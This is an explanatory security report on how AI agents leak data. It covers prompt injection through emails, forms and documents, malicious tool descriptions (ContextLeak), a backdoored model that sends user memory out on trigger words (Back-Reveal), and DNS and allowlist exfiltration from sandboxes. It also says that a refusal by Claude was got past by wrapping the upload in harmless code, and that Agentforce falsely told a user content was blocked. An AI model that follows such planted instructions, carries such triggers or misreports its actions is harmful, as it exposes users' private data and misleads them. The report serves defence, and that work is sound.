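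Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the findings sobering but expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped. The researchers attacked their own copy, so they didn't show that McKinsey's customer data was exposed. But Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and classified it as critical, which makes the mechanism hard to dispute. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet, though some may have had no private data or no way to send mail.

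Flaws reported in 2026 allowed the same kind of attack through web forms instead of email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a Copilot flaw (CVE-2026-21520) in which text entered in a SharePoint form could make connected actions email customer data to an attacker. An attacker could exploit Salesforce's Agentforce in the same way through a public form for sales enquiries. Microsoft and Salesforce have patched these flaws.

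### The web setting that left a web tool on

Rovo is an agent from Atlassian, whose products Jira and Confluence hold many companies' task lists and internal documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows how to extract data from Rovo using a tool that appears to be read-only.

The victim uploads an online guide to organising tasks without knowing that it contains hidden instructions, then asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as it should, but then adds what it found to the end of an address on the attacker's server and opens that address without asking for approval. A user who returns to the chat later finds suggestions for the tickets but no trace of the request to the attacker's server.

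PromptArmor found that the attack still worked even when an organisation turned off web search for Atlassian's Rovo, which an administrator might reasonably expect to stop the agent from contacting outside sites. The setting disabled searching but left Rovo with the separate tool that opens search results, and that tool accepted any address, including one the agent had just made up. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026 and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

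A company can check for this mistake without knowing how the product works. It can turn the setting off, ask the agent to open a harmless page on a server the company controls, and check the server's log for the request. It should repeat the test for each way the agent can make a request. Rovo could also make requests by displaying Markdown images, so disabling only the page-opening tool would not have been enough.

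### A tool designed to receive the conversation

All of these attacks used legitimate tools, but a user can also install a malicious one, such as the mail tool MITRE describes that secretly copies in the attacker. Such a tool can steal the messages it handles but usually can't see the rest of the conversation, because it receives only the arguments the model writes. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model write the conversation into those arguments.

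The attack used only the tool's name and description. The description presents the tool as a normal starting point for every task and implies that the tool needs the full request to work correctly. It doesn't tell the agent to ignore its instructions or reveal secrets, so it reads like insistent vendor documentation.

A language model, Qwen-3-8B, wrote the descriptions, and the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. They built 800 simulated users, each with a request, a conversation history and three to five legitimate tools. In every round of training, the model wrote 512 candidate names and descriptions, and the researchers tried each one on an agent serving a simulated user. A candidate that the agent ignored scored 0. One that the agent chose scored 1 plus a bonus for how much of the context $C$ appeared in the arguments $A$:

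$$R_{\text{arg}} = (1-\lambda)\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(C,A)}{\max(|C|,|A|)}\right) + \lambda \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{\big||C|-|A|\big|}{\max(|A|,1)}\right)$$

$\text{Lev}(C,A)$ is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and $|C|$ and $|A|$ are their lengths in words. The first term rewards an exact copy, and the second penalises a copy of the wrong length. The researchers set $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 3$. If the context has 100 words and the agent passes on all but the last ten, the terms come to 0.9 and about 0.72, for a total score of about 1.81. (When the target was the user's list of tools, the bonus was simply the share of tool names that leaked.)

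They then tested the results on 200 new simulated users, and on agents running other models:

| Agent's model | Chose the tool when the target was the user's request | Conversation history | List of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training) | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |

When an agent chose the tool, it usually passed it a nearly complete copy of the user's request and the conversation history. The arguments GPT-5.1 passed scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the request and 0.91 for similarity to the history.

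Jia and colleagues also tried a version of the attack on Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the malicious tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 cases. They suggest that more capable models may be easier to exploit because they follow tool descriptions better. The evidence is mixed, since GPT-5-mini disclosed the user's request more often than GPT-5.1 did, and the Claude test used a different set-up.

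Four detectors, including one made for MCP tools, missed at least 97% of the malicious descriptions because they look for instructions that sound hostile, which these descriptions don't contain. Two methods of training a model to resist injection cut the selection rate from 43% to 10% or less when the target was the user's request. But the model in that test picked the correct tool only 18% of the time even without the extra training, so the result is weak evidence about agents that people would use.

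Every test began with the malicious tool already installed, so the rates don't measure how many users would install one. The experiments measured what the agent wrote into the tool's arguments and relied on earlier work for the code that would send that data on. Sending it is easy for an attacker, who controls the tool's server.

A client could inspect tool arguments and block those that contain the user's context. Jia and colleagues note that this trades security against usefulness. A translation tool needs the user's text and a travel tool needs the user's dates, so a filter that blocks all context would break both. A company gets more protection by reviewing and approving tools before employees can install them, and by asking why a tool needs each input. A weather tool that requires the full conversation, for example, should fail the review.

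### A model trained to leak

The model itself can also be malicious. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called *Back-Reveal*, in which an attacker further trains a freely available model and publishes it as a specialist for some field, such as medical care. A user downloads the model and connects it to a search tool and a session memory, which stores facts about the user. The model behaves normally until a question contains certain words common in that field. It then reads the memory, encodes the contents as a string of letters and digits, and puts the string in the address of what looks like a search request. The request goes to the attacker's server, which returns relevant information so that the model's answer looks normal.

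The researchers trained three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 examples for each set of trigger words. When a question contained the trigger, the models read the memory and then made the outside request at least 94% of the time. With triggers of two or more words, they did so on at most 0.3% of ordinary questions. Their scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested only the quality of the answers would probably notice nothing. The experiments were run in a sandbox with invented user data.

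The attacker's server can also steer the conversation. If the server doesn't yet have the user's location, it can return a passage explaining that network speed varies by region, which may lead the model to ask where the user lives. Such passages got through the search ranking and two commonly used filters 81% to 87% of the time.

Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns would yield about 7.8 of 10 personal details from a fully cooperative user, and 0.8 from a user with a one-in-four chance of cooperating each turn. They modelled these figures rather than measuring them, and they call the higher one an upper bound. Their published formula gives only about 5 to 6.5 details for the cooperative user, depending on the filters, so the estimates are rough even as model results.

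Back-Reveal doesn't fit the lethal trifecta, because the model can start leaking data without reading any hostile text. Keeping strangers' emails and web pages out of its context would not help, and neither would a prompt injection detector. The remaining defences are knowing where a model came from and limiting what its tools can contact. Zhang and Pei recommend restricting search tools to approved destinations and checking the tools' arguments for long encoded strings, but they did not test either measure. The risk is mainly to companies that run downloaded models themselves and don't restrict outside connections. A hosted service that permits only a few approved connections is less exposed.

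### Asking the user before each call

Many applications ask the user to approve a tool call before it runs. This can work well, since someone who had asked for a summary of open issues would have good reason to refuse a pull request containing their own salary. Claude Desktop asked for approval by default at the time of the GitHub demonstration, but the demonstration assumed a user who had chosen "Always Allow". Invariant Labs writes that many users do this but gives no figure, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* treats it as the researchers' suspicion. The claim is plausible because an agent may make dozens of harmless calls before a dangerous one.

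Approval also depends on which calls the designer thinks need it. Microsoft did not require approval for emails that Copilot Cowork sent to its own user, though these emails could leak data. Rovo opened web addresses without asking for approval. Even when an application asks, users can judge only what it displays. A prompt that says "open a web page?" hides the part of the address that could carry data, and a user who saw the whole address in a Back-Reveal request would find an unreadable string in it. Users would have less reason to refuse a ContextLeak call, because it contains their own request and goes to a tool they installed.

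Often nobody is available to approve an agent's actions. The GitHub workflow and the customer-service agent ran automatically, and requiring approval for each reply would defeat much of their purpose. A CSO Online article reposted on longform.social reports that Salesforce called the theft of data "configuration-specific", because customers could turn on human approval. The researchers who attacked Agentforce, from the security company Capsule, objected. An optional control protects only the customers who turn it on, so Salesforce's answer is a weak defence of the default settings.

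Approval is most useful when it is rare and specific. Dana might read one approval prompt a day with some care, but not fifty. An application could let the agent search and summarise freely, and ask for approval only when a call would send data to a new recipient or make something public. The prompt should show the exact recipient and the full content.

### Separating the tools that read from the tools that send

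A company can avoid relying on the user by dividing the work between two agents. One can read private data but can't contact the outside, while the other can send messages and load pages but can't open the mailbox. An instruction injected into either agent therefore can't make it both read the data and send it out. Zhang and Pei's version of this, proposed for Back-Reveal, requires an agent that has read private memory to get explicit permission before making an arbitrary outside request.

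The company has to divide tools by what they can transmit, regardless of how they are labeled. A tool that fetches web pages belongs with the sending tools. A GitHub server that reads private code and posts public comments belongs in both groups, so the company would have to split its access, for instance by giving each agent a token for different repositories. Users can also undo the separation by connecting another tool.

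The harder problem is that the two agents usually need to exchange information. Suppose a supplier asks Dana when a delivery can take place. The reading agent looks up the date, and the sending agent writes the reply. If the reading agent passes on a free-text note, an injected instruction can make it include the contract price in that note. The sending agent will have no reason to leave the price out of the reply, so separating the agents won't prevent the leak.

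Software between the agents can prevent this by accepting only a narrow kind of answer, such as a date within the next year. A small channel remains, because a compromised agent could choose the date to encode something else. One of 365 dates can carry at most $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits. A price that could be any whole number up to a million takes about 20 bits, so the attacker would need at least three such dates to learn it, and could not get a whole email this way in any practical amount of time. This protection makes the assistant less flexible, since it can now answer only the questions for which somebody has defined a format.

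## Why does data still escape from sandboxes and past lists of approved domains?

Checking an agent's tool calls one by one works poorly when the tool runs code. A call that runs a test suite may start dozens of programs, any of which can connect to the internet. Operators therefore run the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. They often use an *allowlist*, which permits connections to a few destinations and blocks all others.

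A sandbox's network block sometimes fails, as Simonovich showed in ReLeak with Copilot's code interpreter. But data can also get out when the block works as designed.

### How the boundary is built

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, runs on a developer's own machine. It has a sandbox for the shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) that the model writes. Anthropic documents the design in detail. Suppose the agent runs a command that downloads a software package:

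1. The operating system starts the command, and every program the command starts, in a restricted space. On Linux this space has no connection to the machine's network. On a Mac the operating system blocks connections except the one to a proxy.
2. The *proxy* is a program that makes connections on behalf of others. It runs outside the sandbox, where the command can't tamper with it.
3. The command gives the proxy the host name of the site it wants, and the proxy compares this name with its lists of allowed and denied domains.
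4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only back to the local machine, or to the special address where cloud computers collect their own credentials. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an approved name led to.
5. The proxy opens the connection and passes the traffic along, normally without decrypting it.

These limits apply to any command an injected instruction causes the model to run. They are especially important because sandboxed commands can by default read almost every file on the computer, including credential files.

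Some programs don't support proxies. Most database drivers, for example, fail inside the sandbox even if the database is on the allowlist, so developers exempt them, and an exempted command runs with the developer's full access. Claude Code may also offer to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve this, but a standing rule that approves the command also approves the repeat. Administrators can turn these repeats off.

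The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's web-fetching tool and any MCP servers on the machine run outside it, so a short list of domains for the sandbox doesn't limit them. This could mislead an administrator in much the same way as Rovo's web search setting. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to set network rules according to where each tool's connection starts. To cover everything, Anthropic suggests running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

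### What the defaults allow

Products differ a great deal in what they permit before anyone changes a setting.

| Environment | Default network access |
|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Sandbox off. Once it is on, the allowlist starts empty and new domains need approval |
| OpenAI's Codex, as an app, command-line program or editor extension | Sandbox on, no network for commands |
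| Claude's code interpreter, October 2025 | Package managers and a few other sites, on plans with network access switched on |
| E2B, a service that hosts sandboxes for agents | The whole internet |

E2B's sandboxes have internet access by default. E2B explains that customers can turn it off or restrict it, but a customer who forgets has isolated the agent's files while still letting it send data out. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the safer default of no network access. OpenAI describes two settings for allowing limited access, one that turns the network on and another that sends traffic through a proxy with domain rules. A developer in a hurry might turn on the network without setting up the proxy.

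How the rules are written also affects which hosts an agent can reach. In Codex, a plain host name matches only that host, while a wildcard can cover every subdomain. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a denial always overrides a permission, and a lone asterisk permits any public host that no rule denies.

Allowlists also tend to grow. When Claude Code asks about a new domain, the user can choose not to be asked again, which keeps the domain allowed in later sessions. An organisation can lock the list so the proxy blocks every domain the administrators haven't approved.

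For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also restricts web searches to a stored copy of the web. An agent that reads a stored page doesn't send the site a new request, so an attacker who runs the site learns nothing from its log.

### Name lookups that carry data

Before a program can connect to a site, the Domain Name System (DNS) has to translate the site's name into a numerical address. The program sends the name to a *resolver*, a server that the company or its internet provider usually runs. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it queries the name server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner controls.

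Suppose an attacker owns a domain and wants the contract price from Dana's mailbox. Injected code adds the price to the front of the attacker's domain as a subdomain and looks up the resulting name. The resolver has no cached answer for this name, so it forwards the query to the attacker's name server, which records the price. The code never connects to the attacker's machine, and the attack works even if the subdomain doesn't exist.

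A firewall that blocks connections may still permit these lookups, because programs need them to reach approved sites. The channel is narrow, though. A full name can have at most 253 characters. If the attacker's domain and the dots take up 26, there are 227 left for data. DNS treats capital and small letters as the same, so a simple encoding uses 32 different characters, each worth 5 bits:

$$227 \times 5 = 1135 \text{ bits} \approx 141 \text{ bytes}$$

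One DNS lookup can therefore carry a price or a typical API key. Sending a one-megabyte file would take about 7,000 lookups, which a company that monitors its resolver has a fair chance of noticing.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes an attack on Claude Code (CVE-2025-55284) in which text in untrusted code or data got the agent to run shell commands without asking the user. The commands leaked secrets, such as API keys, through DNS requests. Anthropic fixed the flaw in early June 2025.

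The remedy is to check a domain name before anything looks it up. In the current Claude Code sandbox, commands cannot reach a resolver directly, and the proxy looks up only names that have passed its check. A company that builds its own sandbox can do the same, or provide a resolver that answers for approved names and does not forward any others. It also needs to keep public resolvers off the allowlist, since some accept lookups over ordinary web connections. Searching for long or random-looking names is a weaker defence, because an attacker can split the data into short pieces and send them slowly.

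Administrators can test whether DNS lookups leave the sandbox by having the agent look up an invented name under a domain the company owns, then checking the log of that domain's name server. The agent has to run the command itself, because commands that a user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox and would give a misleading result.

### SalesBleed

In September 2026 Zenity published SalesBleed, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that some reports describe as DNS exfiltration. It got past a control that Salesforce had introduced after a similar attack a year earlier.

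That earlier attack, which Noma reported, began with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that turns enquiries from a public web form into customer records. Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, explains that instructions in an enquiry made the agent put customers' email addresses into an image URL. Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have blocked the request for that image, but it still allowed requests to a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain and received the data.

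Salesforce then began enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of approved sites for the links and images in an agent's answers. The Hacker News (2025) quotes a description of it as a "crucial defense-in-depth control" for when an injection has already succeeded.

SalesBleed used the same form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how an outsider, who needed no Salesforce account, submitted an enquiry containing hidden instructions. When an employee had Agentforce process the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions and looked up other customers' records, including company names and deal sizes. It then put this data into a web address in its answer.

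The Trusted URLs filter should have removed the address. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the filter mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences, so an unapproved address got through. Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content even though the request had already gone out. The enquiry also stayed in the database and could take effect again each time someone asked about it.

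Reports of SalesBleed differ on how the data left. Poireault calls the method DNS-based. Antipov describes a browser requesting an image from the attacker's server, and a second version in which Slack requested the address to build a link preview. Both accounts could be right if the data was in the host name, because a browser has to look up a host name before it can request anything from that host. The lookup alone would then have delivered the data, even if something had blocked the image. Neither writer says which part of the address held the data, so SalesBleed is less clear evidence about DNS than the Claude Code flaw.

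Zenity reported the problem on 1 June, and Poireault writes that Salesforce fixed the filter on 18 August. According to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, Zenity confirmed that fix the next day and the last of the related changes on 21 September. These last changes addressed a separate problem that let an outsider use the agent to post phishing messages in a company's Slack. The flaw has no CVE number, and no public source reports a real theft.

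Restricting lookups in an agent's sandbox would not have stopped SalesBleed, because the employee's browser or Slack made the request. A company can hardly limit its staff's browsers to a dozen domains, so the protection here has to come from a filter on the agent's answer. The filter should parse each address by the same rules as the browser and discard any it can't parse with certainty. If the two parse an address differently, an attacker can write one that the filter misses but the browser opens.

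### Approved domains that lead elsewhere

A domain that belongs on the allowlist can still pass data to someone else. EchoLeak and SearchLeak used Teams and Bing this way, through server-side request forgery. Code injected into a sandbox can do the same if the allowlist includes a site that translates web pages by URL. The code submits the URL of a page on the attacker's server, with the stolen data added to it. The proxy permits the request because it goes to the translation site, which then sends the data to the attacker's server when it fetches the page.

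An ordinary redirect is less dangerous than a relay. When an approved site redirects a request, the program in the sandbox has to make a new request, and the proxy checks the new host name too. A relay makes the onward request from its own servers, where the proxy can't check it.

Encryption can also hide a request's real destination from the proxy. Many websites share the servers of a content delivery network, a company that stores and delivers pages for its customers. A program in the sandbox can ask the proxy to connect to an approved site on such a network, then name the attacker's site inside the encrypted request. If the network uses the encrypted name to route the request, it reaches the attacker's site. Security researchers call this *domain fronting*. Google and Amazon began blocking it on their networks in 2018, but Anthropic still warns that it or a similar technique may get past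 Claude Code's proxy, which uses the name the program supplies to decide whether to allow a connection.

To close this gap, a company can use a proxy that decrypts the traffic, checks that the two names match and encrypts it again. The sandbox has to trust a certificate that the company issues. Programs that accept only a site's original certificate will stop working, and the proxy itself becomes sensitive because every password passes through it unencrypted. Anthropic supports replacing Claude Code's proxy with a custom one, but the built-in domain rules then no longer apply to that traffic. A company that installs a proxy only to log connections may therefore remove the allowlist by accident.

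Decryption doesn't help against the translation site, where both names are the same. The company has to take such relays off the list, or permit only the parts of the site that don't fetch outside addresses. It should also remove domains that nobody uses any more. ForcedLeak worked because a domain stayed on the list after its owner had let the registration expire.

### Uploading to the attacker's account on an approved service

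Even when a sandbox can reach only services that the company knows and uses, an attacker can also be a customer of many of those services.

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on Claude's code interpreter, which runs programs for users of the Claude assistant. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the default network setting was named "Package managers only" and permitted a short list of domains. The list began with Anthropic's own API, which includes a Files API for storing uploaded files in a customer's account. The attack went as follows:

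1. A user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions.
2. Claude follows them and collects private data. In the demonstration it used its ability to search past chats, and saved the user's most recent conversation to a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs a short program that uploads the file to Anthropic's Files API, using an API key that the attacker has put in the document.
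4. Anthropic's servers store the file in the account the key belongs to. The attacker logs in and opens it.

Anthropic's documentation gave a limit of 30 megabytes per file, and the program could upload several files. Sending one file of that size through DNS would take more than 200,000 lookups. The uploads would also look normal to anyone monitoring the traffic, because Claude's interpreter connected to Anthropic's own service.

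The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then began to refuse, apparently because a plainly visible API key looked suspicious. Disguising the key didn't reliably prevent the refusals, but surrounding the upload with harmless code did. Rehberger didn't publish the exact text. The refusals probably made the attack less reliable, but they can't replace a network block.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour, saying that it concerned model safety and was out of scope. Rehberger objected that protecting people from adversaries is a matter of security, while safety concerns accidents. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and blamed the closure on a process error.

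Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending data to outsiders, and recommended that users monitor Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. This is hard for someone who has asked for a summary and sees a program run for a few seconds. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that some plans had network access on by default, so not everyone had chosen to accept the risk.

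The same route still worked in January 2026. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) reports that PromptArmor used it against Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. Cowork also limited outgoing web traffic to a list of approved domains, and the list again included Anthropic's API.

Rehberger suspected that other domains on Claude's default list could be used in the same way, and Anthropic warns Claude Code users that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can make exfiltration possible. An attacker can create a free GitHub repository and include a token for it in the injected instructions. The allowlist can't distinguish that repository from the company's, because both have the same host name.

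### Rules that depend on whose account it is

Rehberger proposed that the interpreter's sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A proxy could enforce this by decrypting requests to Anthropic's API and rejecting any whose key didn't belong to that user. The injected program could still upload the file, but only to the victim's account, where the attacker couldn't open it.

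Claude Code has part of the mechanism needed for this. Its sandbox can give a program a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy swaps in the real key when the program contacts an approved host. This makes it much harder for the program to steal the user's key. It wouldn't have stopped Rehberger's attack, though, because the attacker supplied a key and the proxy replaces only its own placeholders.

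Large cloud providers offer similar rules for whole companies. A *tenant* is one organisation's separate area within a shared service such as Microsoft 365. With *tenant restrictions*, the company's proxy decrypts sign-in requests to Microsoft and adds a list of the tenants that people on its network may use. Microsoft's servers identify the account and refuse to sign it in to any tenant not on the list, so the company doesn't have to work out which account a request is for.

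An attacker can get around a check at sign-in by signing in somewhere else, obtaining a token and putting it in the injected instructions. The program on the company's network then never needs to sign in. Rehberger's attack used an API key in this way. Microsoft's newer version of tenant restrictions addresses this by having some of its services also check requests for data, but a company has to find out which ones.

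A *cloud service perimeter* is a boundary that an administrator draws around a company's cloud projects. In Google's version, VPC Service Controls, services such as storage and databases refuse requests that cross the boundary, even those with valid credentials. Suppose an agent's sandbox runs inside the boundary, and injected code tries to copy customer records to the attacker's storage area on Google Cloud. A domain allowlist would let the request through because the attacker's storage has the same host name as the company's. The storage service refuses the copy because the destination belongs to a project outside the boundary. The perimeter can also stop a thief from using a stolen credential from a computer outside it.

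Amazon's cloud lets a company attach similar rules to the private connection between its network and the storage service. The rules need to check both the identity making the request and the owner of the storage. If they check only the identity, injected code can use the company's own credentials to write to a storage area that the attacker has opened to everyone.

These perimeters cover only some of the provider's own services, so a company that relies on one also has to block other routes to the internet. If an administrator makes an exception that permits copies to a partner's project, the agent can also send data there, and the company then depends on the partner's controls.

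Many services on a coding agent's allowlist have no such rule, or offer it only to some customers. For those services, a company may be able to allow downloads and block uploads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for the cloud version of Codex that restricts the domains an agent can contact and the HTTP methods it can use. HTTP, the protocol of the web, uses GET to request a page and usually POST or PUT to upload something. Blocking POST and PUT would have stopped an upload like Rehberger's, but a GET request can still carry data in its address. Blocking POST also breaks some legitimate downloads, because Git, the standard tool for sharing code, uses POST even to fetch a repository.

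For software packages, a company can avoid the problem by keeping copies on its own server and letting the sandbox reach only that server. The server should download approved packages on a schedule. If it instead fetches any package the agent names, it relays the agent's requests to the outside, and the agent can send data out in the package names.

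## What can leave through an inference API itself?

An agent with no web tool and no sandbox still needs a connection to its model. If an outside provider runs the model, every prompt leaves the company's network by design, and a firewall that blocked this traffic would stop the agent from working. People use "exfiltration through an inference API" to describe four problems, each with its own attacker and victim.

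| What leaves | Who takes it | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, or a working copy of the model | A customer who sends many queries | The people in the training data, or the model's owner |
| A company's data, with the AI provider as the carrier | An intruder already on the company's machines | The company |
| Files and paid usage in an account with the provider | Anyone who finds or steals the API key | The account's owner |
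| The topic of an encrypted conversation | Anyone who can watch the network traffic | The user |

### Drawing training data out of a model

Suppose Dana's company trains a small model further on old contracts and offers it to customers as a chatbot. Training may have left traces of the contracts in the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, even though the contracts are not in the chatbot's context and it has no tool that opens them.

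*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker needs a copy of the record, or a good guess at it, and usually an API that reveals how probable the model finds each word. Models tend to predict text from their training better than similar text they have not seen. The attacker can therefore score a text $z$ by comparing the chatbot with a reference model that never saw the contracts:

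$$s(z) = \log P_{\text{chatbot}}(z) - \log P_{\text{reference}}(z)$$

If the chatbot assigns a probability of 0.02 to a sentence about a certain customer's price and the reference model assigns it 0.00001, the sentence is 2,000 times as likely under the chatbot, which was probably trained on it. A stock legal phrase would be likely under both models, so the ratio would be close to 1. The attacker learns only whether the text was probably in the training data, but that can be harmful. If a model was trained on the records of patients with one illness, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

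*Model inversion* means reconstructing an input from the model's outputs. In the textbook case, an attacker adjusts an image until a face recognition model identifies it as a certain person with high confidence, and the result resembles that person's face. Language models allow a more direct method, *training-data extraction*. The attacker enters the beginning of a document, collects the model's continuations, and keeps those to which the model assigns unusually high probability. The model is most likely to reproduce passages word for word if they occurred many times in the training data.

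These attacks can extract only what the model was trained on. They pose little risk to a company that puts documents into the context of a hosted model if its contract forbids the provider to train on them. The chatbot trained on contracts is much riskier. Removing passwords and repeated passages before training helps, as does hiding the probabilities, although an attacker can still read the text the model generates. The safest rule is to offer such a model only to people who are allowed to read everything it was trained on.

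### Copying a model by asking it questions

*Model extraction* means building a working copy of a model from its answers. The usual method is *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The student's developer sends the teacher a prompt $x$, receives an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make that answer more probable, which reduces the loss

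$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A developer can distil a teacher model without access to its weights. Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but doing this to a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

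Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) gives much larger numbers. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" covers all three months.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
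| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that open accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which a busy coding agent could plausibly send. A single prompt usually looks harmless too, so somebody can spot the campaign only by comparing accounts and finding thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same few skills.

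Whether ordinary answers count as exfiltrated data is debatable, since the provider sends them out on purpose and objects to who gets them and what for. Claude's *reasoning traces*, the working it writes before an answer, fit the definition better because Anthropic tries to withhold them. Its API returns a reference to the full trace, and the customer's software can send that reference back in later turns. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the references back into text. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each asking for the reasoning in a different way. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the requests that had worked.

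Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, which also support the export controls it lobbies for. It attributes the campaigns using network addresses and request metadata that outsiders can't inspect. But Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee about similar conduct by DeepSeek, and that Google documented extraction attempts against Gemini. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that names six companies and calls distillation the core of their AI development.

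The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after mid-2025, when R1 was already public. The exchange counts show how much the companies collected but don't measure how much their models improved. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, fewer exchanges were enough for a significant improvement.

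To defend against distillation, Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans whole networks of accounts, and can require users to verify their identity. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The three agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

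One laboratory's defences may also just send the attacker to a less protected model. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then turned to another American company's top model and the older Claude Opus 4.6 because its employees judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

### Prompts that went to a different company

Customers of the companies running these campaigns were victims too. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests. DeepSeek did the same to selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their saved sessions to Claude.

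One engineer, who thought they were using Kimi, exposed internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies. Xiaomi's traffic included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users writing in at least a dozen languages. Many of them had reached the model through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic could describe these requests because it had received them, although the users had never chosen to send it anything.

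Resellers can leak data in the same way. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that it did so to collect conversations for training.

No allowlist would catch any of this, because the first connection goes to a provider the company has approved. After that, the company depends on the provider's honesty and its contract with the provider. If the model's weights are public, as they are for many Chinese models, the company can avoid the problem by running the model on its own servers.

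### Why output limits protect weights but not passwords

An intruder on a laboratory's servers could try to copy the weights themselves, which would give an exact copy of the model where distillation gives an imitation. The size of the weights makes this difficult. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If $S$ is the size of the data and $B$ is the amount that can leave per day, the theft takes

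$$T = \frac{S}{B}$$

A terabyte takes 100 days to exfiltrate at 10 GB a day and 1,000 days at 1 GB a day, by which time the laboratory may have replaced the model. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on outbound data for the systems that hold its weights, reasoning that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage.

Bandwidth limits are a good defence for a laboratory guarding model weights, but they are nearly useless for protecting the mailbox of Dana's company, because the secrets in it can be very small. A 50-byte password fits in one request. Even under a limit of 1 GB a day, which averages about 11,600 bytes a second, sending it takes about four milliseconds. A limit low enough to block the password would also stop the model from answering in full sentences. The same is true of a contract price, an API key or a short customer list.

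The calculation for weights also assumes that $B$ covers every route. An intruder with ten routes, each limited to 10 GB a day, needs ten days instead of 100. An intruder who accepts a slightly worse model can store each weight in half a byte instead of two, which cuts the time over a single route from 100 days to 25. A delay protects the weights only if someone is looking for the theft during that time.

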